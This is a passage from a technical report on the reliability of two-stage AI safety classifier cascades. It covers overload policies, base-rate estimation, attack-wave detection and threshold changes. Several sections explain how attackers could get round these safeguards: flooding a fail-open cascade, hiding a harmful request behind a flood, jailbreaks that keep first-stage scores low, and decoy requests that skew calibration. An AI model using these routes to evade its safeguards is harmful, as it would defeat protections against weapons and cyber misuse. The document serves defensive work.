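| Fail closed | 3,900 | 19,000 |
| First stage alone | 18,200 | 350 |
| Fallback | 3,900, and 37,000 go to the weaker model | 280, and 18,700 go to the weaker model |
| Delayed review | 40,900 | 280 |

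With enough capacity, the same cascade would miss 5,000 attacks and refuse 450 harmless requests. Failing closed reduces the missed attacks to 3,900 only because it also blocks some attacks that the second stage would have cleared by mistake.

If a missed attack is as bad as 100 false alarms, failing closed is far better than failing open in this example. But suppose a hardware fault shuts down the whole second stage while the base rate is only 0.01%. Failing closed would then refuse about 55,000 harmless requests per million to stop about 95 attacks that the second stage would have caught, or roughly 580 refusals per attack. With the same 100-to-1 weighting, failing open would do less damage. The right choice therefore depends on the base rate as well as the harm at stake.

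Failing open relieves the second stage's queue, provided that the system also drops the late check, because a client whose request passes unchecked has no reason to retry. Failing closed can prolong the overload because clients may retry blocked requests.

The first-stage option is a good compromise, as the table suggests, only if the first stage gives most attacks high scores. A jailbreak that lowers those scores would make the option almost as permissive as failing open. Blocking everything that the first stage would normally escalate avoids this problem but creates many false alarms.

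Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides unusually direct evidence on that trade-off. In auto mode, classifiers, rather than the user, approve Claude Code's actions. The first stage gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and is instructed to err toward blocking. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flags.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
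| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If the second stage were unavailable and the first stage's verdict were final, Claude Code would miss fewer dangerous actions but block about 21 times as many harmless ones. The figures for real dangerous actions are imprecise because they are based on only 52 actions. For the cascade that protects Claude from weapons-related requests, the same policy would refuse 5.5% of all traffic, about 110 times the usual flag rate.

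Falling back to a weaker model reduces the harm of both kinds of error, since a harmless user still gets an answer and an attacker gets a less useful one. But the weaker model also needs capacity and usually has its own safeguards. For example, when the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request to Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead, but its own safety systems may also block the request. If both models used the same second stage, a fallback would lengthen the queue. A fallback can also fail because too many requests switch to it at once, as the lockouts that Pandey and Singh observed show.

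Delayed review can lead to action against the account and provide examples of a new jailbreak, but it doesn't stop the first harmful answer. In the illustrative case, ordinary traffic leaves 40% of the second stage's capacity free. Using that capacity to check the remaining requests after the surge would take about one and a half times as long as the surge itself. Delayed review suits harms that build up over many requests better than those a single answer can cause. It also suits agents poorly, because their actions may be impossible to undo.

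### What developers have published

Microsoft documents a fail-open policy for its Azure OpenAI service. According to *Content filtering overview*, if the content filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering." The response has status code 200, which normally means success, and includes an error message in the filter results. The same rule appears in *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of the documentation, and was still in the documentation in April 2026.

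Microsoft advises application developers to check for the error message. A developer who does so can discard the unfiltered answer, so that the application fails closed. Monitoring only status codes will not reveal that the filter has stopped working. Pandey and Singh argue that failures of this kind, which pass every standard health check, are the most severe in practice because they don't trigger an alarm. Microsoft's policy is not evidence of how developers treat requests about weapons, because its filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with optional detection of jailbreaks, and the company does not describe it as a cascade.

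Claude Code appears to do the opposite, blocking an action if its classifier returns an error, times out or gives an unreadable verdict. finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier* found this in the program's code, and Claude Code Internals' *YOLO Classifier* reaches the same conclusion. Both are readings by outsiders and may not match the current version. In a related case documented by Anthropic, a new session starts in a mode where the user approves actions if auto mode is unavailable, for instance because the company has temporarily turned it off.

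This policy affects many people, because auto mode became the default on several plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The system also has an agent stop and ask the user after three denials in a row, or 20 in total, and ends the process if no user is present. This limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps pursuing a forbidden result, but it also restricts retries.

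Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use cascades to screen requests about weapons and cyberattacks, but they do not appear to have published what happens when the second stage is overloaded. OpenAI's monitor pauses some risky answers until a separate check finishes, so it in effect fails closed during the pause, but how long a pause can last is not public. Pal and colleagues explain how Uber routes requests around broken machines, but not what happens to a request whose check times out. Pallakonda and colleagues' research system treats an unreadable verdict from the judge as a block.

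Developers have a reason not to disclose what a cascade does when its second stage is full, since an attacker who knew that it failed open would know it was worth overloading. But without that information, customers and regulators can't tell whether a published recall figure still holds during an attack wave.

### Deliberate flooding

The overload described so far is a side effect of many people trying a jailbreak, but someone could also cause it on purpose. If a cascade fails open, a flood of suspicious-looking requests lets other requests through without a second check. If it fails closed, the flood blocks legitimate users whose questions need that check. In the illustrative cascade, the second stage has room for about 36,700 more checks per million requests of ordinary traffic, so a flood about 4% as large as that traffic could use up that room.

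*From Shield to Target* (2026) says that a guardrail for AI agents must block harmful actions while allowing harmless ones, and must also return a verdict within a predictable amount of time and computing. Attackers can exploit the conflict between these goals when the guardrail reasons before it decides, because some inputs then take much more computing than others. To detect this kind of attack, the developer has to measure how much computing each check uses, as well as count requests. The developer also has to set a maximum amount of computing per check.

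Unusually long requests do less damage to other users than earlier research suggested. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that modern serving software largely isolates users from one another, because it starts a new request whenever a running one finishes. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were adversarial, other users waited only about 3% to 6% longer for an answer to begin. But all requests share the same memory, and exhausting it could make everyone wait many times longer. A developer therefore needs alarms for memory as well as processor use.

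### Defenses against overload

The most direct defense is reserved capacity. To keep utilization at 60% when attacks make up 10% of traffic, the second stage in the example would have to be 2.7 times as large. The same increase in Anthropic's production system would raise its overhead from 3.5% to about 9% of the older classifiers' overhead, still only a third of what the earlier two-stage system needed. The probe's low cost makes spending highly sensitive to surges, but it also leaves money to prepare for them. Between surges, the extra hardware could run low-priority work that the developer can interrupt at once, such as checks on a random sample of requests that the first stage passed.

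Limits on each account stop one user from filling the queue. It makes sense to limit only escalated requests, since other requests don't use the second stage. The limits are less effective against coordinated groups. Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the distillation campaigns, and with a limit of ten escalated requests per account per day, that many accounts could still send 240,000 a day.

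Limits can also block legitimate customers. In *AzureOpenAI Error*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer reported that Azure had temporarily blocked access during a load test. The reply, which was not official policy, suggested that automatic systems may treat a sudden high volume as abuse even if the content is harmless.

When the second stage can't check everything, the developer has to choose what to leave out. Shedding load by risk means first checking the requests where a missed attack would do the most harm, such as possible weapons requests before possible spam. Within one category, an uncertainty band also reduces the number of checks. With the band, the second stage in the illustrative surge would run at 95% of its capacity rather than 161%. The queue would stop growing, but by the simple formula delays would still average 20 service times, so the band alone would not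 be enough for a live conversation.

A system can also shed the requests that need the most compute. Pal and colleagues' guardrail rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, 2.1% of Uber's traffic, before they reach the expensive chips. This keeps delays predictable, but a general chatbot with the same rule would turn away anyone who pasted in a long document.

The order in which the second stage handles requests also matters. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that turning away client requests, the usual response to a retry storm, doesn't address its cause. In their model, serving original requests before retries can prevent the self-sustaining overload without making clients wait longer between attempts. Zhang and Wang compared several remedies for the surge at 2.7 times capacity, measuring how many requests that arrived during the surge eventually got a complete answer.

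| Remedy | Did service recover? | Surge requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51% to 53% |
| Allow retries only up to 10% of first attempts | Yes | 51% to 54% |
| Refuse new work when 100 requests are in the system | Yes | 41% |
| Cap of 100, newest requests first | Yes | 93% to 94% |
| Attach a retry to the work already in progress for that request | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late |

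The last remedy is promising for automatic retries, because a second copy of the same request can wait for the verdict on the first. It would not help against attackers who reword each attempt. It requires the system to keep working on a request for a while after the client disconnects. When Zhang and Wang had the system cancel abandoned work immediately, the retries had nothing to attach to, and service did not recover.

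When a cascade fails open, serving the newest requests first means the oldest ones time out and pass unchecked, so an attacker could send a harmful request and follow it with a flood. The rule is safer when the cascade fails closed. For the cache problem, *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* reports that pausing work already under way ended the slowdown far more reliably than turning away new requests.

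A developer also needs reliable measurements to know when to apply these measures. When retries were on and abandoned work was canceled, vLLM's counter of processed text missed between a third and half of what the system had computed, because it records a prompt only once the answer begins. An automatic system that added hardware based on that counter would have underestimated the load.

### Charging for refused requests

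Charging for refusals can deter some attackers. If a developer charges only for answers, attackers can probe the safeguards for free until they succeed, and can also flood them for free with requests that are certain to be refused. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company charges for some refusals that come before any output on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards."

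The charge applies when a classifier for biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models stops a request. These categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. A refusal in any other category, including cybersecurity, is free if it comes before the answer starts. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the text produced up to that point.

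Restricting the charge to the most accurate classifiers makes sense, because a false alarm now means a legitimate user is charged and gets no answer. But this restriction excludes cybersecurity, where Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 led to many refusals of legitimate work and where charging for them would be hardest to justify. The policy also has little effect on an attacker who uses a stolen account or someone else's payment details. Anthropic has not published evidence of how much the policy reduces attacks.

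### Human review queues

Human review is the slowest stage, and developers can't add trained reviewers as quickly as they can add chips. On Azure, for example, authorized Microsoft employees may review flagged content and confirm or correct the classifiers' decision. A backlog delays action against abusive accounts and the discovery of false alarms, but it doesn't delay users' answers, because these reviews take place after the fact.

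Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each flagged request. At a base rate of 0.01%, the illustrative cascade flags about 600 requests a day. Reviewing them takes 30 hours, which requires five people if each reviews for seven hours a day. At a base rate of 1%, the cascade flags about 10,000 requests a day, which would require 72 people. Fraud analysts face similar limits on how many alerts they can handle.

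Reviewing every flag is less useful during a wave. At a base rate of 1%, about 95% of the flags in this example are correct, and a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that share to within about two percentage points. Reviewers could spend the rest of their time on appeals from blocked users, who are more likely to have a legitimate complaint, and on requests that the first stage escalated but the second cleared, which might include attacks the cascade missed.

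Asking users to approve actions spreads the work over more people, but they may not look closely. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and introduced auto mode partly because people stop paying attention after many approvals. An overload that switches many users back to manual approval would therefore replace the classifier with people who often approve actions without really checking them.

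## Telling an attack wave from a change in ordinary traffic

Suppose the flag rate of the illustrative cascade, which has 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate, rises overnight from 0.06% to 0.145%. The base rate π may have risen tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Or π may still be 0.01% and the false positive rate may have risen to about 0.135%, perhaps because a new group of users has arrived. An attack wave is a reason to lower the threshold and a wave of false alarms is a reason to raise it, so a developer who guesses wrong will either let more attacks through or block even more of the new users.

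### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

If the developer knows the cascade's error rates, the flag rate is enough to calculate the base rate. Subtracting a from both sides of F = πR + (1 − π)a and dividing by R − a gives

π = (F − a) / (R − a)

This estimate, called the adjusted count, gives a base rate of 0.1% when the flag rate is 0.145%. It gives the same result whether the cause is an attack wave or a change in ordinary traffic, because the developer is still using the old false positive rate of 0.05%.

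When attacks are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong, even without new users. The table shows the estimates the developer would get from slightly wrong values of a.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimate when π is 0.01% | Estimate when π is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.021% | 1.01% |
| 0.05% (correct) | 0.010% | 1.00% |
| 0.06% | Slightly below zero | 0.99% |

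On a quiet day, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false positive rate either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero, but in a large wave it hardly matters. To measure the rate to within 0.01 points with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 190,000 requests known to be harmless. Narrowing the margin to 0.001 points would take about 19 million. Errors in recall matter much less. If recall were 95% and the developer assumed 90%, the quiet-day estimate would be only about 6% too high.

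A change in the base rate is easier to estimate than its level. If both error rates stay the same, the change in π is the change in F divided by R − a, so a small error in a almost cancels out. In the example, the flag rate rises by 0.0855 points, which implies π has risen by 0.09 points.

### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, generalized this calculation to any number of classes. Their method, black-box shift estimation, needs only a classifier's predictions and has four steps:

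1. Run the classifier on labeled examples and record how often each combination of prediction and true class occurs. These frequencies form the confusion matrix, C.
2. Run the classifier on new, unlabeled traffic and record the share of each prediction. These shares form a vector, μ.
3. Solve Cw = μ. Each entry of w is the factor by which one class has become more or less common.
4. Multiply the old share of each class by its factor to get the new share.

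With only two classes, harmful and harmless, black-box shift estimation is the same as the adjusted count. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, describes it as a rediscovery of that method, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge a 1966 forerunner in epidemiology.

The method assumes label shift. Every class in the new traffic must also appear in the labeled data, and the classifier's predictions must differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that solving them "might amplify slight errors in the confusion matrix".

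Rare classes make this worse. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that applies only above a minimum number of labeled examples. If 0.01% of the examples were attacks, that minimum would be more than 200 billion, even for a perfect classifier. If half were attacks, it would be about 2,500. This is a worst-case bound, and smaller samples may work in practice, but it shows why a developer should calibrate on a collection enriched with attacks. The developer would still need to know the false positive rate very precisely.

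Lipton and colleagues also use the classifier's predictions to test whether the class shares have changed. In their example, a hospital's model normally predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients, then suddenly in 5%. Under label shift, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the class shares change, so a standard statistical comparison of old and new predictions can detect the shift. For a cascade, this test is quick and needs no labels. But an influx of chemistry students would also change the predictions, and the test would wrongly indicate an attack wave.

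### The Saerens method

The methods above discard information by reducing each score to a yes or no. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the full probabilities instead. Their method is a form of expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden labels and updating the quantity of interest:

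1. Start with the old base rate as the first guess.
2. Correct each request's probability of harm for the current guess, using the standard formula for a new base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new requests. The average is the next guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the illustrative cascade reports only two probabilities, 16% for flagged requests and 0.0005% for the rest, and both are correct on quiet traffic. When 0.145% of requests are flagged, the Saerens method's estimate of π rises with each iteration from 0.01% to 0.024%, 0.046%, 0.070%, 0.086% and 0.094%, and then settles at 0.1%. The adjusted count gives the same answer when there are only two possible scores. With a full range of scores, the Saerens method can also use the difference between a request that barely crosses the threshold and one that looks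 like an obvious attack.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that the Saerens method is guaranteed to find the true class shares only if the probabilities for every class are correct, and that weaker forms of calibration are not enough. Their method relaxes this requirement by starting with the most confident predictions and updating the class shares one item at a time. It did better than the Saerens method on two image collections, but it also assumes label shift.

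The Saerens method requires accurate probabilities, which a cascade may not produce, because a threshold set to flag the top 0.1% of conversations needs only a good ranking. The developer would also have to apply the method to the first stage's scores, because the second stage scores only the conversations that the first escalates.

Saerens and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers from two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, their method estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. They also describe a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the new base rate explains the data significantly better than the old one. The test detected a change in all ten runs at each of eight altered shares, and in none when the share was unchanged. However, the tested shares ranged from 10% to 90%. An error of 4.7 points is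 tolerable in that range, but it is 470 times the illustrative base rate of 0.01%.

*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) presents a newer method that gives a range for the base rate instead of a single figure. The method sorts the scores into bins, learns from labeled examples how each class spreads across them, and calculates which base rates could plausibly have produced the new pattern. The range allows for chance variation in both the labeled and the new data. It does not allow for new users whose harmless requests score differently, because the method assumes that each class keeps its old distribution of scores.

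### When label shift does not hold

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) ran the most informative test of that assumption in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. They trained on 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics at a time, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of about 500. When only that share changed, by 50 percentage points, the Saerens method was off by 2 to 3 points on average, the adjusted count by about 9, and a plain count of the classifier's predictions by about 17.

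The ranking reversed when the type of product changed instead. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of items changes but the chance that any given item is positive does not. It resembles the arrival of new users with unfamiliar but harmless questions. González and colleagues trained the methods only on electronics reviews and tested them only on book reviews, with half the reviews positive in both cases. The Saerens method was off by 20 points and the adjusted count by about 15. Averaging the classifier's probabilities without correction did best, with an error of 6.5 points.

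González and colleagues also changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive book reviews, much as a spreading jailbreak adds attacks of one kind. The corrected estimates got worse, while the plain count improved because two of its errors partly canceled out. They conclude that corrections can do harm when the classes change, and that there is no general way to tell which type of shift has occurred.

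Some departures from label shift do less damage. When the type of product and the share of positive reviews both changed moderately, the Saerens method was still among the best. But it can fail badly if its input is poor. In Moreo's tests under covariate shift on film and business reviews, the basic version did worse than several alternatives, and a version that first recalibrated the probabilities with a technique designed for covariate shift produced extremely large errors.

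Two kinds of remedy try to model the change more closely:

- **Reweighting:** *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives more weight to labeled examples that resemble the new data when estimating the classifier's error rates. This usually helped under covariate shift, but made the estimates significantly worse on one dataset where the measure of resemblance was probably unsuitable.
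- **Subclasses:** *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* assumes that each class contains hidden subclasses and that only their proportions change. A developer could likewise estimate separate shares for known families of jailbreaks and known groups of users.

The subclass approach suits cascades better, because both attack waves and new audiences usually make one kind of request more common. It still can't account for a technique absent from the labeled data.

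All this evidence bears only indirectly on safety cascades. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) found no earlier discussion of using such estimates to monitor online content. A test sample of 500 reviews also can't represent a base rate of 0.01%, or one request in 10,000.

### Signals that separate the causes

The developer can't tell an attack wave from a change in ordinary traffic by the flag rate alone, and has to look at other measurements. The table compares quiet traffic with three illustrative causes of a higher flag rate. The new jailbreak is the one described earlier, where the first stage escalates half of the attacks and the second stage flags 80% of those. The new users are the chemistry students.

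| Per million requests | Quiet traffic | Ten times as many known attacks | New jailbreak | New harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| Flag rate | 0.06% | 0.145% | 0.145% | 0.15% |
| Escalation rate | 5.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of escalated requests flagged | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 16% | 66% | 66% | 6% |
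| Attacks missed | 5 | 50 | 1,290 | 5 |
| Attacks never escalated | 2 | 20 | 1,070 | 2 |

The quickest way to tell an attack wave from false alarms is to read a random sample of the flagged requests. In a sample of 20, a reviewer would expect about 13 harmful requests during an attack wave, but only about one if the new users caused the extra flags. At three minutes per request, the review takes an hour. Payment companies, by contrast, may wait weeks for customers to dispute a fraudulent charge.

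Reading works less well where harm depends on the sender's intention, as with penetration tests, so reviewers would also need information about the account.

Score histograms can help before anyone reads the requests. Under the earlier assumptions about the uncertainty band, a tenfold rise in known attacks triples the share of requests above the band's upper edge, from 0.026% to 0.08%, but leaves the share inside the band at about 5.5%. The students' requests would mostly add to the share inside the band. The developer can also look for the mixture of old harmful and old harmless scores that best fits the new histogram. If no mixture fits well, something other than the base rate has changed. A good fit doesn't prove that only the base rate changed, because new harmless requests may happen to score like old attacks.

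**The second stage's confirmation rate**, the share of escalated requests that the cascade flags, is harder to interpret. It rises in all three cases, because the second stage also makes more mistakes on the students' questions. It is more useful alongside the escalation rate. Known attacks add about as many escalations as flags, while the students add about 25 times as many. A low confirmation rate does not prove that traffic is harmless, since a jailbreak that fools the second stage produces many escalations and few flags.

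**Clusters of near-identical prompts** point to a shared source, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. The developer can convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group prompts whose numbers are close, and check which groups have grown. People who copy a jailbreak tend to keep the text around the request and change the request itself, so grouping by overall structure may work better than grouping by subject. However, a cluster can be harmless, such as when a class of students pastes in the same exercise, and attackers can make their prompts less alike by having a language model rewrite each one.

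**Account age and concentration** show who is behind the increase. Many flags from accounts created in the same week suggest a campaign, but a university that signs up a whole course also creates many accounts at once. Old accounts are not necessarily safe, since some may be stolen. The developer can measure concentration by squaring each account's share of the additional flags, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If 850 accounts each cause one additional flag, the result is 850. If one account causes half of them, the result is about 4, and the developer is probably dealing with one persistent person.

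None of these signals reliably separates the new jailbreak from the wave of known attacks. The first four measured rates in the table, from the flag rate to the share of flags that are harmful, are the same in both cases, and the adjusted count gives a base rate of 0.1% for both. But 1,290 attacks get past the cascade with the new jailbreak, compared with 50 with the known techniques. Most of the additional attacks never reach the second stage.

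### Auditing traffic that the first stage passed

To measure recall, reviewers need a random sample of all traffic, including requests that the first stage did not escalate. If they examined only escalated requests during the jailbreak, they would see the second stage flag 80% of the new attacks and conclude that recall on the new technique is 80%, when it is really 40%. The better a jailbreak keeps the first stage's scores low, the fewer of its attacks they would find.

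The difficulty is that missed attacks are rare. If a share q of unescalated requests is harmful, the number of random samples needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

On quiet traffic, only about 2 in a million unescalated requests are attacks, so the reviewers would need about 1.4 million samples, or about 70,000 hours of work at three minutes each. With ten times as many known attacks, they would need about 140,000 samples. With the new jailbreak, they would need about 2,600, or 130 hours.

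A modest audit is therefore good at revealing a serious new gap but almost useless for measuring ordinary recall. If reviewers examine 2,600 unescalated requests, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack in the jailbreak case and about a 5% chance in the wave of known attacks. If they find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence that attacks make up no more than about 3/2,600, or 0.12%, of unescalated traffic, which still allows for about 1,100 missed attacks per million requests.

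Estimating the size of the gap takes more work than finding it. For a margin of error of about 20% either way, the reviewers need to find roughly 100 missed attacks, which would take about 88,000 samples in the jailbreak case.

Sampling some requests more heavily can reduce the number that reviewers need to check. Suppose that the 5% of unescalated traffic with scores nearest the threshold contains 80% of the missed attacks. Reviewers who sampled only that slice on a quiet day would need about 88,000 requests instead of 1.4 million. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, they must weight each one they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. They also need some samples from the lowest scores, because a first stage can misclassify an unfamiliar attack with high confidence, as in Majhi and colleagues' tests.

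The developer could also run the second stage on a random sample of unescalated requests and have people read only what it flags. This would allow a much larger sample, but it won't reveal a technique that evades both stages. Reviewers, whether people or models, also raise false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, an audit of 1.4 million unescalated requests would produce about 1,400 false discoveries and perhaps three real ones. Each request labeled harmful therefore needs a second, independent check.

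### How quickly to raise an alarm

These investigations take time, so the developer needs a rule for when to start one. The simplest rule is a limit on the number of flags per hour. It works for large jumps but is slow to detect small ones because it ignores earlier hours.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

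Here x(t) is the number of flags in hour t, and k is an allowance slightly above the normal hourly number. The sum stays near zero on ordinary traffic and climbs when the hourly number of flags keeps exceeding k. The rule raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit.

Suppose a service with a million requests a day normally flags 25 an hour, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 30. If attacks cause the rise, the base rate has more than doubled, from 0.01% to about 0.023%. When hourly counts vary only by chance, the best allowance is (30 − 25) / ln(30/25), or about 27.4. The table gives approximate results for three rules, including how long each takes to detect the larger jump to 60 flags an hour that a tenfold rise in attacks would cause.

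| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay at 30 flags an hour | Average delay at 60 flags an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 or more flags in one hour | 35 days | 45 hours | 1 hour |
| CUSUM with a limit of 26 | 1 month | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| CUSUM with a limit of 40 | 13 months | 16 hours | 2 hours |

CUSUM detects the small rise more than four times as fast as the hourly limit, with about the same number of false alarms. Raising CUSUM's limit from 26 to 40 makes false alarms about 13 times rarer but adds six hours to the detection delay. The lower limit is better if a false alarm only takes an hour of reading flagged requests, but the developer might prefer the higher one if the alarm automatically tightened the safeguards for every user.

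Real traffic is less regular than this calculation assumes. Flags follow daily and weekly cycles, so the developer should compare each hour with what is normal for that time of the week. One user who retries a blocked request 20 times can also set off an alarm, so it is sensible to run a second CUSUM on the number of accounts with flags. Each additional chart adds false alarms, though. Ten independent charts that each give one false alarm a month would together give one about every three days.

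If the developer keeps updating the normal level from recent traffic, it can miss attacks that increase slowly enough, because each week's flags become part of the next week's normal level and the sum never climbs. To catch a slow rise, the developer also has to compare current traffic with a fixed earlier period for which reviewers have labeled a random sample.

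## Changing thresholds and classifiers during a wave

Once reviewers confirm that attacks have become more common, the developer can lower the thresholds within minutes. If the additional attacks resemble the old ones, the old and new base rates determine how far to lower the thresholds.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

The standard correction for a new base rate becomes a simple addition when the scores are log-odds:

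corrected log-odds = original log-odds + (log-odds of π₁ − log-odds of π₀)

If π rises from 0.01% to 1%, its log-odds rise from −9.2 to −4.6, so the developer adds 4.6 to every score. For a request with a 2% probability of harm, this raises the log-odds from −3.9 to 0.7, or a probability of about 67%, and a cascade that blocks at 50% would now block it. Lowering the threshold from 50% to about 1% without changing the scores has the same effect. The developer has to correct both stages, since the first limits what the second can catch.

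In an artificial test by Saerens and colleagues, the uncorrected classifier was right 90.1% of the time when one class had shrunk to 10% of the data. Correcting its outputs with an estimated class share raised this to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share.

The correction fails if the scores are badly calibrated. If a classifier is overconfident and one unit of its score corresponds to only half a unit of true log-odds, the threshold has to move by 9.2 units, and a developer who moves it by 4.6 makes only half the necessary change. Averaging the scores of two stages can also produce a poorly calibrated final score, even if each stage is well calibrated.

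The correction also fails if the attacks have changed. If a new jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score to 0.001%, the correction raises it only to 0.1%, still far below any practical threshold. Tasche gives a way to check for this. Label shift doesn't change the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. If reviewers label a sample of new traffic and find a clearly different AUC, something besides the base rate has changed, but an unchanged AUC doesn't prove that only the base rate has.

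Tasche points out that many adjustments give scores whose average matches the new base rate. Knowing that rate is therefore not enough to choose between them. For example, the developer could multiply every probability by the same factor and cap the results at 100%, but this would treat some requests as certainly harmful without any evidence for that certainty.

If label shift does hold, the developer needs relatively few new labels. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) analyzes a method that first calibrates a classifier on plentiful old data and then adjusts it for the new class shares. By the paper's bounds, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about a hundred times as many new labels with this method, but about a thousand times as many when calibrating from scratch.

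### Why the flag rate should not stay constant

A developer might instead reset the threshold every day so that the cascade always flags the same share of traffic. This keeps the number of refusals and the reviewers' workload steady, but it can disable the cascade during a wave. The flag rate then caps recall in the same way that a quota caps the share of attacks escalated:

recall ≤ F / π

If the flag rate F stays at 0.06% while π rises to 1%, the cascade catches at most 6% of attacks. In a million requests it flags 600, so at least 9,400 of the 10,000 attacks get through. The illustrative cascade would have missed only 500 with its old threshold. The daily reset raises the threshold when the developer should lower it, and a chart of the flag rate doesn't show the problem.

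Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their threshold on WildChat, a fixed collection of old conversations. The same procedure would be dangerous if a developer replaced WildChat with last week's live traffic and kept the rule of flagging the top 0.1%.

### Attack traffic in the calibration data

The safer target is a constant false positive rate, but measuring it requires harmless requests, and recent traffic contains unlabeled attacks. Suppose a developer takes 100,000 recent requests, assumes they are all harmless, and sets the threshold to flag the top 100, or 0.1%. If 50 of those 100 are attacks, the real false positive rate is about 0.05%, half of what the developer intended, and recall is lower than it could be. If the sample contains more than 100 high-scoring attacks, the threshold falls within the range of their scores, and the classifier misses some of them.

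Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that this kind of contamination makes a detector too lenient whenever the hidden attacks tend to score higher than the harmless items. They also explain that deleting the highest-scoring items without looking at them removes harmless ones too, so the threshold falls too far and false alarms exceed the target. They propose labeling a limited number of the highest-scoring items, for example 50, and deleting only the real outliers. In the example above, reading the top 100 requests at three minutes each would take five hours.

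Their proof assumes nobody is manipulating the data. An attacker could send harmless requests that sound alarming, which reviewers would correctly label as harmless and keep in the sample. If 50 of these decoys reached the sample of 100,000, they would use up half the allowance for false alarms and push the threshold up. The developer can limit this by letting each account contribute only a few requests to the sample and excluding accounts created since the wave began.

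*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examines a related attack on a detector that keeps updating its model of normal traffic. How far an attacker can shift that model depends on the attacker's share of the traffic and on the highest false positive rate the operator will accept. The paper therefore recommends stopping updates when the false positive rate exceeds a set level, and finds 0.5% reasonable in its simulation. The operator has to measure that rate on a separate set of requests that the attacker can't influence.

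Setting thresholds on a clean, hand-picked collection avoids contamination but can cause a detector to flag too many harmless prompts from real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on four open models and twelve families of attacks. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated set of instructions. One detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting its thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But for one model, Llama-2, average recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, so much of the detector's apparent strength had come from a threshold that flagged more harmless prompts than real users would have tolerated.

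The best calibration set is therefore real traffic from before the wave, with labels for its highest-scoring requests. If new users arrive at the same time as the wave, this set becomes outdated, and the developer needs to add a labeled sample of their requests.

### Speed and side effects of the remedies

Moving a threshold is one of several possible responses. The times in the table are rough estimates, except those for retraining, which match one company's experience.

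| Remedy | Time to take effect | Works best against | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a threshold | Minutes | More attacks of known kinds | More false alarms for all users and more escalations |
| Add a narrow rule or classifier | Hours | A technique with a recognizable form | Reworded attacks get through, and old rules accumulate |
| Retrain on a few examples | 16 to 24 hours | A new technique and its close variants | Recall on other attacks may fall |
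| Set separate thresholds by account or product | Minutes, if the groups already exist | Attacks concentrated in one group | More refusals for that group's harmless users, and attackers may switch groups |
| Give verified professionals separate access | Days or weeks | False alarms on legitimate specialist work | Excludes people who can't prove their role, and attackers may steal accounts |

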